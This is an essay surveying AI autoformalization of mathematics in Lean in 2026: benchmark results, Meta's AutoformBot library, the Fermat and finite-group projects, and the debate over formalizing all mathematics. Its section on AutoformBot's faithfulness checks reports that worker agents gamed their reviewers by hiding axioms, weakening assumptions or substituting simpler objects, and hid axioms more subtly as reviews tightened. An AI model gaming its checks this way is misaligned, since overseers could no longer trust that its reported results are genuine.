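*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gave models tools from the start. Its 200 problems come from textbooks and qualifying exams in subjects such as analysis, probability and algebraic geometry. A model has 40 turns to search Mathlib, run Lean code and submit one proof. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.5%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 18.5%. Scores tended to be higher for models that ran code more often, while some models wasted their turns searching for lemmas that did not exist.

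By 29 October, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and the specialized system AlephProver had each proved all 100 problems in the private half of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra proved 99. Opus 5.5 cost an average of 96 cents per problem.

Vals AI, which runs the leaderboard, warns that these scores are not comparable with those from earlier versions of the benchmark. The current version is still hard for older models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, which scores only 26%.

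Low scores on the leaderboard can be misleading, because a model that never submits a proof gets no credit. DeepSeek V4 scored 16% although nearly every proof it submitted was valid, because it usually used up its 40 turns before submitting one.

A larger budget can also help. AlephProver, which runs outside the 40-turn system, failed one algebraic geometry problem with a spending limit of $75 but solved it for $113 when the limit was $500.

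### Analysis problems and MathAdv

Models still scored very low in 2026 when they had to prove a theorem in a single reply. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, half from undergraduate textbooks and half from PhD qualifying exams. Three experts reviewed each Lean statement by translating it back into ordinary mathematics. The models had to write whole proofs without tools.

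The main measure was pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. If a model produces n proofs of a theorem and c of them are correct, the estimate for k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one correct proof in 32, pass@8 is 25%. gpt-oss-120b, one of the models tested on MathAtlas, proved only two of the 100 undergraduate theorems in 32 attempts. Its pass@8 averaged 0.5% over the whole set.

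GPT-5.5 did best, proving 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of the others. As in *FATE*, models were much better at informal proofs than at formal ones. GLM-5.1, an open model, wrote 90 correct informal proofs at the lower level and 75 at the higher one, according to GPT-5.5, which graded them. In Lean, GLM-5.1 proved one theorem at the lower level and none at the higher one, even with 32 attempts.

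Yuan and colleagues tried to separate the abilities involved with MathAdv, published in August 2026, which has Lean statements for 298 problems in 13 fields. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, scored highest in the main comparison, with 21.9%, while GPT-5.4 scored 10.6%. (These percentages correspond to 70 and 34 problems out of 320, so the total apparently includes problems without a Lean statement.) Yet GPT-5.4 picked the most useful theorem or method in 82.9% of the multiple-choice questions about the same problems.

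Running as an agent in Codex, GPT-5.4 proved 21 problems it had missed without tools. Most of the agent's proofs were short, and only seven used a chain of three or more intermediate results. Wording also affected success. Experts rewrote 30 problems so that they looked different but needed the same mathematics. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved six of the originals but not their rewritten versions, and whenever it proved a rewritten version, it had also proved the original.

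### AutoformBench

AutoformBench, which Cabannes and colleagues published on 26 November 2026, is the largest test of agents on advanced material. Its 341 tasks come from 24 sources, many of them lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in fields from algebraic topology to high-dimensional statistics. The researchers looked for theorems that Mathlib does not contain.

Experts with at least a PhD wrote each theorem in Lean, along with any definitions needed to state it. A second expert reviewed the result, and so did the researchers, with help from AI models. This work included correcting the sources. One book, about functions F that assign a number to every subset of a finite set V, gives a formula for the smallest value of F:

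min F(A) = F(V) − min ‖s‖₁

On the left, A ranges over the subsets of V. On the right, s ranges over certain vectors whose entries add up to F(V), and ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the entries' absolute values. Suppose V has one element, F(V) = −1, and F is 0 on the empty set. The smallest value of F is then −1. The only possible s is also −1, so the right-hand side of the printed formula is −1 − 1 = −2. The Lean statement corrects this error by halving the right-hand side.

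Of the 341 tasks, 230 have a single missing proof. The others have up to 59, and an agent must complete them all. The agent also receives the relevant part of the book, including the informal proof, and can spend up to $200 on each task. When it finishes, Comparator checks the proofs against the original statements, and Nanoda, an independent proof checker, checks them again.

| Model | Tasks solved | Share |
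|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 52.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 44.0% |

Of the tasks, 129 were solved by all nine models and 59 by none. Only Astra solved another 66, and it missed just one task that another model solved. Task difficulty was thus largely consistent across models. Tasks for which Astra needed more code were usually solved by fewer models.

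Success rates still varied widely by subject. Astra solved all 25 tasks in high-dimensional statistics but only 11 of the 27 on elliptic curves. However, the results give little evidence that particular models specialize in particular subjects.

The runs cost $125,606 in total, or about $41 per attempt at a task, and 62% of the money was spent on failed runs. The $200 limit seldom caused a failure, since the model stopped before reaching it in 1,327 of the 1,369 failed runs.

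### One reply compared with an agent

Cabannes and colleagues also tested two of the models without the agent. For each of the 230 tasks with a single missing proof, the model received the Lean files and the text from the book and had to answer in one reply, without running Lean or correcting its work. The model settings and the grading were the same as before.

| Model | One reply | Agent |
|---|---|---|
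| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 (2.6%) | 163 (70.9%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3 (1.3%) | 148 (64.3%) |

The nine theorems proved in one reply were among the easiest in the benchmark. Every model in the main test solved them when working as an agent. Sol typically needed 19 turns as an agent for the ones it had proved in one reply, compared with 102 for all the tasks it solved. The researchers did not run this comparison with Astra, so its score in one reply could be much higher.

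An agent also uses far more computing time than a single reply, which might explain part of the difference. But extra attempts help much less without feedback. The models in *FATE* had 64 attempts per problem and still solved almost none of the hard ones. Requena and colleagues found that revising a proof after seeing its errors worked better than writing the same number of independent proofs.

### Which tools mattered

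The agents in AutoformBench had three kinds of help besides tools for reading and editing files. A scratchpad ran short pieces of Lean code, a build command compiled the whole solution, and Loogle searched Mathlib. To see which of these mattered, the researchers removed them from the agent and tested it on a fixed set of 72 tasks:

| Tools available | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
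| All tools, three runs | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
| No scratchpad | 45 | 36 |
| No Loogle | 44 | 35 |
| No build command | 39 | 24 |
| No scratchpad or build command | 4 | 1 |
| File tools only | 1 | 1 |

Removing only the scratchpad or only Loogle made almost no difference. Removing only the build command hurt Gemini more than Sol, which ran the build through the scratchpad instead on 26 of the tasks. With both the build command and the scratchpad removed, the agents got no feedback from Lean and solved almost nothing. They could still search Mathlib and revise their files as often as they liked, so more time to think did not make up for the missing feedback.

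The agents could do without Loogle partly because they could search Mathlib's files instead. Without it, Sol typically made about 55 file-reading calls per task, up from about 7. Moalla and colleagues found a larger effect when an agent lost every means of looking things up. Without search tools, a scratchpad or a tool for inspecting definitions, h1 solved 49 of the FATE-X problems instead of 63. Restoring any one search tool or the scratchpad recovered most of the loss. The reduced version still compiled the proof after every edit, which may be why it solved nearly half the problems.

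Persistence also affected how many tasks the agents solved. If an agent in AutoformBench reported failure before using 10% of its budget, the program normally told it to continue. Without this rule, Gemini would have solved 138 tasks instead of 179, and DeepSeek 141 instead of 180. Astra would have solved only 12 fewer, and Claude Opus 5 the same number.

Claude Opus 5 solved 218 tasks in Claude Code and 211 in the researchers' own agent. It solved 20 tasks only in Claude Code, and in 18 of these the researchers' agent had followed the same mathematical approach but stopped too soon. On Bézout's theorem, which counts the points where curves meet, the researchers' agent wrote 442 lines and left the central part unfinished, while Claude Code wrote 1,740 lines and completed the proof.

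### The theory that agents built

In Astra's 281 successful solutions, the lemmas and definitions that the agent added made up 94.0% of the lines, and the required proofs only 6.0%. The agent added lemmas in 92.9% of the solutions and new definitions in 73.3%. Cabannes and colleagues traced every definition and lemma that the required proofs used, so these figures exclude abandoned attempts.

A typical solution had about 300 lines, with 20 supporting lemmas and 3 new definitions. The longest had 2,640 lines. Tasks with a single missing proof also needed supporting theory, and 67.8% of Astra's solutions to them introduced new definitions.

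Agents can therefore build at least some of the theory that Mathlib lacks. But the experts had already written the definitions that determine each theorem's meaning, and the agents could not change them. If an agent defines a helper concept badly, its proof may fail, but this doesn't change what the target theorem claims, as a translator's own definitions can.

### One-shot scores and statement translation

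In the AutoformBench experiment, Sol scored only 2.6% in one shot but could write most of the graduate-level proofs with access to Lean, so low one-shot scores elsewhere may also understate what a model can do with Lean. MathAtlas also used single replies, and most of its failures were code that did not compile, the kind of fault that Lean's error messages reveal.

The size of the improvement does not carry over to translation, partly because statements are shorter than proofs. Suppose each line of Lean independently has a 1% chance of containing a mistake. A 300-line proof would then be free of mistakes only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), but a 10-line statement would be correct 90% of the time. Allowing only one reply therefore hurts long proofs much more than short statements. The newest models already write valid Lean for most undergraduate statements in one reply, though a MathAtlas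 item that needs several new definitions would take more code.

When the formal statement is given, an agent can also usually tell when it has finished, because a complete proof that Lean accepts is a success. In AutoformBench, the agents' final reports of success or failure agreed with the grader in 2,959 of 2,969 cases. When an agent translates a statement into Lean, however, Lean's acceptance doesn't show that the translation means the same as the original.

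The value of the textbook probably differs as well. Cabannes and colleagues removed the book from all 341 tasks and found almost no effect. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with it and 200 without it, and Gemini solved 136 and 133. Both models ran at lower reasoning settings than in the main test. Sometimes the book's proof even hindered the agents, because a different proof was easier to write in Lean. The agents could manage without the book because experts had already put its notation and assumptions into the Lean statements, which nobody has done for the MathAtlas items.

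## Formalizing whole textbooks and landmark proofs

Rammal and colleagues at Meta reported on 27 May 2026, about two weeks after MathAtlas appeared, that formalizing core graduate mathematics at scale was "now economically and technically feasible". This seems hard to reconcile with the top score of 9.8% on MathAtlas. Their evidence was a library of Lean code that their system, AutoformBot, had produced from 26 textbooks. AutoformBot's agents had to write the definitions and statements as well as the proofs, whereas agents in AutoformBench start from statements that experts wrote.

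The library is called ATLAS. It is unrelated to the MathAtlas benchmark and to ATLAS-L, one of the models tested on MathAtlas, so "Meta's library" is a clearer name.

### How AutoformBot works

AutoformBot treats a textbook as a software project that many programmers share. Rammal and colleagues ran it mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, and the work proceeds as follows:

1. A script lists the definitions, lemmas, theorems and other statements in the book. These are the targets.
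2. An agent called the orchestrator reads the book and creates a task for each target. If theorem B uses definition A, the task for B has to wait until the task for A is finished.
3. Each task that is ready goes to a worker agent, which has its own copy of the code. The worker can run Lean, search Mathlib and revise its code for up to 250 turns. Several workers can race on one task, and the first acceptable result wins.
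4. A reviewer agent compares the result with the book and approves or rejects it.
5. Approved changes enter a queue. The system combines a batch of them and compiles the whole project. If this fails, it splits the batch until it finds the change responsible.
6. After each merge, other agents grade the targets that the change affected and create a new task for each fault, such as a remaining `sorry`.
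7. When a task fails, another agent studies the record of the attempt and writes a guide, which the next worker has to read before starting.

The researchers tested parts of this design on a set of lecture notes with 39 targets. With a fixed budget, the full system completed 77% of them. It completed 64% when the orchestrator could not revise its plan, 57% without the guides from failed attempts, and 51% without the grading after each merge. In a longer run with one worker per task, Opus 4.6 completed 92% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46%.

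### Output and cost

Meta's library has over 45,000 declarations (definitions, theorems and other named items) and about 484,000 lines of code. All but one of the 26 sources are course materials from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. AutoformBot ran for about a week on each book, with either no human input or a few messages of general advice a day.

The system formalized 2,855 of the 4,007 targets, or 71.3%, but did not finish any of the books. The results varied widely:

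| Book | Targets formalized | Lines of Lean | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Analysis | 175 of 177 | 2,224 | 586 |
| Number Theory I | 460 of 576 | 54,760 | 15,424 |
| Algebraic Geometry I | 112 of 186 | 27,393 | 7,629 |
| Representations of Lie Groups | 74 of 185 | 50,594 | 45,384 |

The token counts are weighted by typical prices, so an output token counts as five ordinary input tokens. The total for all the books was about 183 billion. Rammal and colleagues give no dollar figure, but at $5 per million input tokens, for example, the total would be about $916,000, or $320 per successful target. At the same price, each success would cost about $17 for real analysis and about $3,070 for Lie groups.

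Most of this difference probably comes from how well Mathlib covers each subject. Because it already covers real analysis, a successful target there needed about 13 lines, while the book on Lie groups took nearly 700 lines per success. Lie theory is also one of the main subjects in MA-Hard. The researchers stopped work on a book when each new success required much more computing than the last, so a larger budget would have raised the 71.3%.

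### How AutoformBot checked faithfulness

Workers sometimes got around the checks by hiding axioms deep in the code, changing a theorem's assumptions, or replacing a difficult object, such as a manifold, with a much simpler one. Such a false definition could spoil many later statements. When the researchers made the reviews stricter, the workers hid axioms in subtler ways.

To catch such faults, a program traces everything each target depends on and flags suspicious patterns, such as a definition that ignores its inputs. Three judges then score the target from 0 to 5, one on faithfulness, one on whether the proof is genuine, and one on code quality. A target passes if it gets at least 3 from each. A faithfulness score of 3 allows only minor differences from the book, and a judge that calls a difference "significant" can give no more than 2.

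The judges ran on Opus 4.6, the same model as the workers, so they may have missed some of the same errors. A target could also pass if its proof used another target that the system failed to prove, and the agents could declare a result as an axiom if the book gave no proof of it. The 71.3% is therefore not the share of statements that the system proved completely from Lean's own axioms.

Mathematicians who know Lean reviewed the formalization of Richard Stanley's notes on algebraic combinatorics. They approved most of it, but the last two results depended on axioms that the agents had added. In one lemma, the agents also assumed a formula that they should have proved. Elsewhere, they corrected an error in the notes. One theorem, as stated, implies that (3 + 4i)/5 is a root of unity, meaning that some positive power of it equals 1. This is false, and the Lean version adds the missing assumption.

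The automatic checks had passed 37 of the 39 targets in these notes, which is close to the reviewers' verdict. But this was one of AutoformBot's best results, and the reviewers found that it had failed to formalize the hardest statements faithfully, so errors could be more common in books with harder material.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Later projects in 2026 were much larger. In September, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The same month, the mathematician Scott Armstrong described a series of smaller formalizations. The table includes one of them, the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem about fluid flow.

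| Project | Time | Lines of Lean | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | 13 million | Stated the goal and suggested priorities |
| Finite simple groups | 24 days | 43.1 million | Supplied a plan and directed the agents |
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem | about 48 hours | 414,000 | Chose the sources and instructed the agents |

Formalizations on this scale used to take years. In *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, Min and colleagues list several earlier projects, including the formalization of the Odd Order Theorem, which began in 2006 and took experts six years. That theorem is just one part of the classification of finite simple groups.

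Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used a platform called Prove2Me. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, two of its members built the platform with two other researchers. Prove2Me keeps a shared graph of theorem statements, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. Each statement has a plain-language description so that agents can find and reuse it. The platform also keeps statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation.

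Dozens of agents worked in parallel, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and produced about six billion output tokens. Before working on a statement, they usually had other agents check that it was true, which caught several false statements early. People occasionally gave instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

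The agents still relied heavily on earlier human work. They followed a published account of Andrew Wiles's proof, used Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two existing formalization projects. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, led one of those projects. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that the result shows nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalization can now do.

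The theorem is easy to state in Lean:

```lean
theorem fermat (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  sorry
```

This version uses only natural numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check its meaning in a minute. Anthropic used Comparator to confirm that its own version matches the statement in Mathlib. The proof depends on 29,511 intermediate theorems. Differences between these theorems and their published versions do not affect whether the main theorem is true, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

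Many of the intermediate theorems differ from those in the literature. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) compares the code with its sources and reports that the code's statements often specialize or repackage published results.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite groups are built from finite simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen families of groups "of Lie type", and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

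The statement is much harder to check than Fermat's. A reader has to examine the Lean definitions of the groups on the list, because a mistake in any of them would change the theorem's meaning.

People had a larger part in formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), credits 31 people, eight of them for mathematical contributions. It also shows the team's initial plan for the agents, which divides the proof into milestones and lists the sources for each part.

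The team found many errors in the published proof. Most were small, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing assumptions, but 34 required more significant departures from the literature. The most serious was a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which forced the team to take a different route. The project therefore needed new mathematics as well as translation.

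### Armstrong's research papers

Companies with large budgets carried out the Fermat and finite groups projects, but Armstrong's work suggests that one mathematician can now formalize a research paper. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026), a blog post from 4 October, describes seven formalizations that Armstrong and collaborators completed in two to three weeks. Formalizing a 145-page paper that Armstrong had co-written took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines.

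Armstrong recommends a $200 subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, preferably both, and a server with many processors. The user collects the paper to be formalized or, for a well-known theorem, several accounts of its proof. One agent then manages the project while up to 12 others write and check the code. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, writes most of the code and gets about 80% of it right. More capable models correct the rest.

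The managing agent first draws up a graph of the proof. The agents then write the main theorems and key lemmas in Lean and "freeze" them, so that nobody can later replace a difficult statement with an easier one. Someone still has to check that the frozen statements are faithful. Armstrong, an expert on the papers' subject, could do this, but a user who does not know the field could freeze a wrong statement without noticing.

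### A logic textbook as a connected theory

Models did much worse in a controlled test that also used a whole textbook. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, built LCS-Bench from a textbook by Jean Gallier. They first formalized the book in Lean without Mathlib, producing 4,076 declarations and more than 85,000 lines.

AI agents wrote much of this code, but experts spent about six person-months correcting it. They rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, unstated assumptions and central theorems. One error was in a rule of logic that allows us to conclude that everything has a property if we can prove it for an arbitrary object y, provided that y does not appear in the assumptions. Without that condition, we could assume that y is even and conclude that every number is even.

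The book gives the condition at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Lean accepted the incomplete definition. Later, an agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that depended on the condition and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. An expert traced the failure to the missing condition. In other cases, agents kept adding workarounds to a false statement, and the experts had to remove everything built on it.

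To test models, the researchers removed one textbook item at a time from the finished code. The model received the text of the item, the earlier Lean code the item depends on, and a template with the names it had to use. A program compared its answer with the expert-approved version. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7, both run as agents with 20 turns, tied for the best score among 17 models at 20.3%. With three attempts per item, every model stayed below 26%. Scores were close to zero on two chapters about advanced results in logic.

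When a model had to formalize a whole subsection, its score fell to single digits. This drop could have happened even if connected items were no harder, because a subsection has 2.82 items on average, and a model with an independent 20.3% chance of getting each one right would complete only about 1% of such subsections (0.203²·⁸² ≈ 0.011). There is clearer evidence that context is a problem in a different experiment, where adding related but unnecessary definitions to the Lean code lowered every model's score even though the item to be translated was the same.

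These scores probably understate how often the models translate faithfully, because the program accepts only answers it can show are equivalent to the reference, so a correct definition with a different structure can fail. The models are also older than those used in the autumn projects, and LCS-Bench has no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

But model age does not explain why AutoformBot did so much better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 20.3% on LCS-Bench, while AutoformBot, running mainly on the same model, formalized 71.3% of its targets. AutoformBot gave its workers many more turns and let them retry after failures. It could also use Mathlib and choose its own definitions, and its grader was more flexible. The comparison also raises doubts about Meta's library, because LCS-Bench's experts had to rewrite much of what similar agents produced, and nobody corrected AutoformBot's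 output on that scale.

### What projects and benchmarks can measure

A finished formalization shows that a task is possible, and anyone with a large enough computer can check it by compiling the code. An average benchmark score could not show that AI agents can formalize a 15,000-page proof. But finished formalizations do not give a success rate, because the teams chose their targets, worked until they succeeded, and had no reason to report any theorems they had given up on. They also tended to choose well-documented mathematics. Wiles's proof has had three decades of commentary, whereas a system tested on MathAtlas receives a single passage without the rest of the book.

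Projects also test their definitions. A wrong definition will often make a later proof impossible, as the rule in Gallier's book did, which gives someone a reason to look for the error. On MathAtlas, no later work depends on a translated definition, so only the judge can detect an error in it.

A benchmark has the advantage of counting failures as well as successes. MathAtlas applied the same method to about 43,000 definitions and statements, including obscure and badly extracted ones that no formalization project would choose. Readers can therefore use its results to compare models, or to estimate how the same models would do on a passage from a similar book. The results cannot show what a team could achieve with better tools, more time and expert help.

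AutoformBot falls between the two. Its 71.3% is a true success rate because the researchers listed all the targets in advance and reported the failures. However, they chose the books, and the system had about a week for each.

### The debate over formalizing everything

The success of these projects has led some people to propose formalizing all known mathematics. Asher argued for this in September 2026, saying that AI systems will soon produce more mathematics than people can read and can build only on what is already formal. Every new result would then require a formal version of the theory it depends on.

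Asher's example is OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The argument is short but uses class field theory, a part of number theory that Mathlib did not contain. A Lean version that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, while a complete version took 1.2 million, so the background made up about 97% of the code. Different groups now repeat such work in incompatible forms.

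Asher would prefer to do this work only once, and supports Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal for a public library in which each concept has one definition and each result one proof. Lichtman estimates that the library would need about 10 billion lines. Compiling the Fermat proof takes five and a half hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, and at the same rate, 10 billion lines would take nearly six months. Asher accepts that Lean would need much better infrastructure.

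On 16 October 2026, Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues, all prominent in the Lean community, replied to such calls in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. They support the goal but fear that a hurried effort will do "lasting damage". They argue that formal code has little value if nobody uses it. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so they think a formal proof is valuable only if it helps mathematicians generalize results, connect fields or improve concepts.

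They cite the formalization of Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in higher dimensions. In February, Math, Inc. used AI to complete a proof that another team was already formalizing. The original team found the company's code harder to clean up than to rewrite, so it discarded the code and wrote a better version, still with a lot of help from AI. Buzzard is likewise continuing with the Imperial College project.

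Asher agrees that the Fermat code would be hard to build on, because it proves many results only in the special cases it needs. Asher sees this as a reason to coordinate the work and start now. Avigad and colleagues want the same kind of shared library but put quality before speed. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026), a review of their post, lists existing efforts that could contribute. These include Mathlib and the Annals Challenge, which states theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* without proving them.

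In September, Buzzard told Anthropic that AI-written formalizations were "now robust enough to be built upon", referring to the many layers of the Fermat proof, each of which uses the ones below. The October post describes the same code as probably having little ongoing value. The two comments are compatible, because code can be sound enough to support the rest of its own project and still be too specialized to be useful elsewhere.

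The most disputable claim in the October post is that a bad formalization is worse than none. The sphere-packing team could discard the AI code and continue, and Buzzard's project has not stopped. Avigad and colleagues worry that a failed effort could waste millions of dollars, discourage good research and make it hard to try again, but neither of their examples shows this happening. AutoformBot and LCS-Bench support their concern on technical grounds, because in both projects a false foundational definition damaged the work that depended on it. In a single library for all of mathematics, such a mistake could affect far more work.

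They also recognize that checking correctness is sometimes valuable in itself. They say that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is mostly incomprehensible, and that the Lean version convinced people the result is right.

Axiom has since tried to produce a library that others can use. On 4 November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a Lean version of the whole 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry, in about 16 million lines. Each declaration links to the corresponding passage in the original, and users can import the definitions and theorems into their own proofs. Avigad and colleagues proposed testing whether mathematicians do so, and after one month it is too early to know.

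Formalization may lose some of its value even if machines write excellent code. In *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, the Mathlib maintainer Filippo Nuccio argues that people understand mathematics better by formalizing it, and that this understanding is the content of what they produce. A mathematician who imports a finished library gets the theorems without having formalized them.
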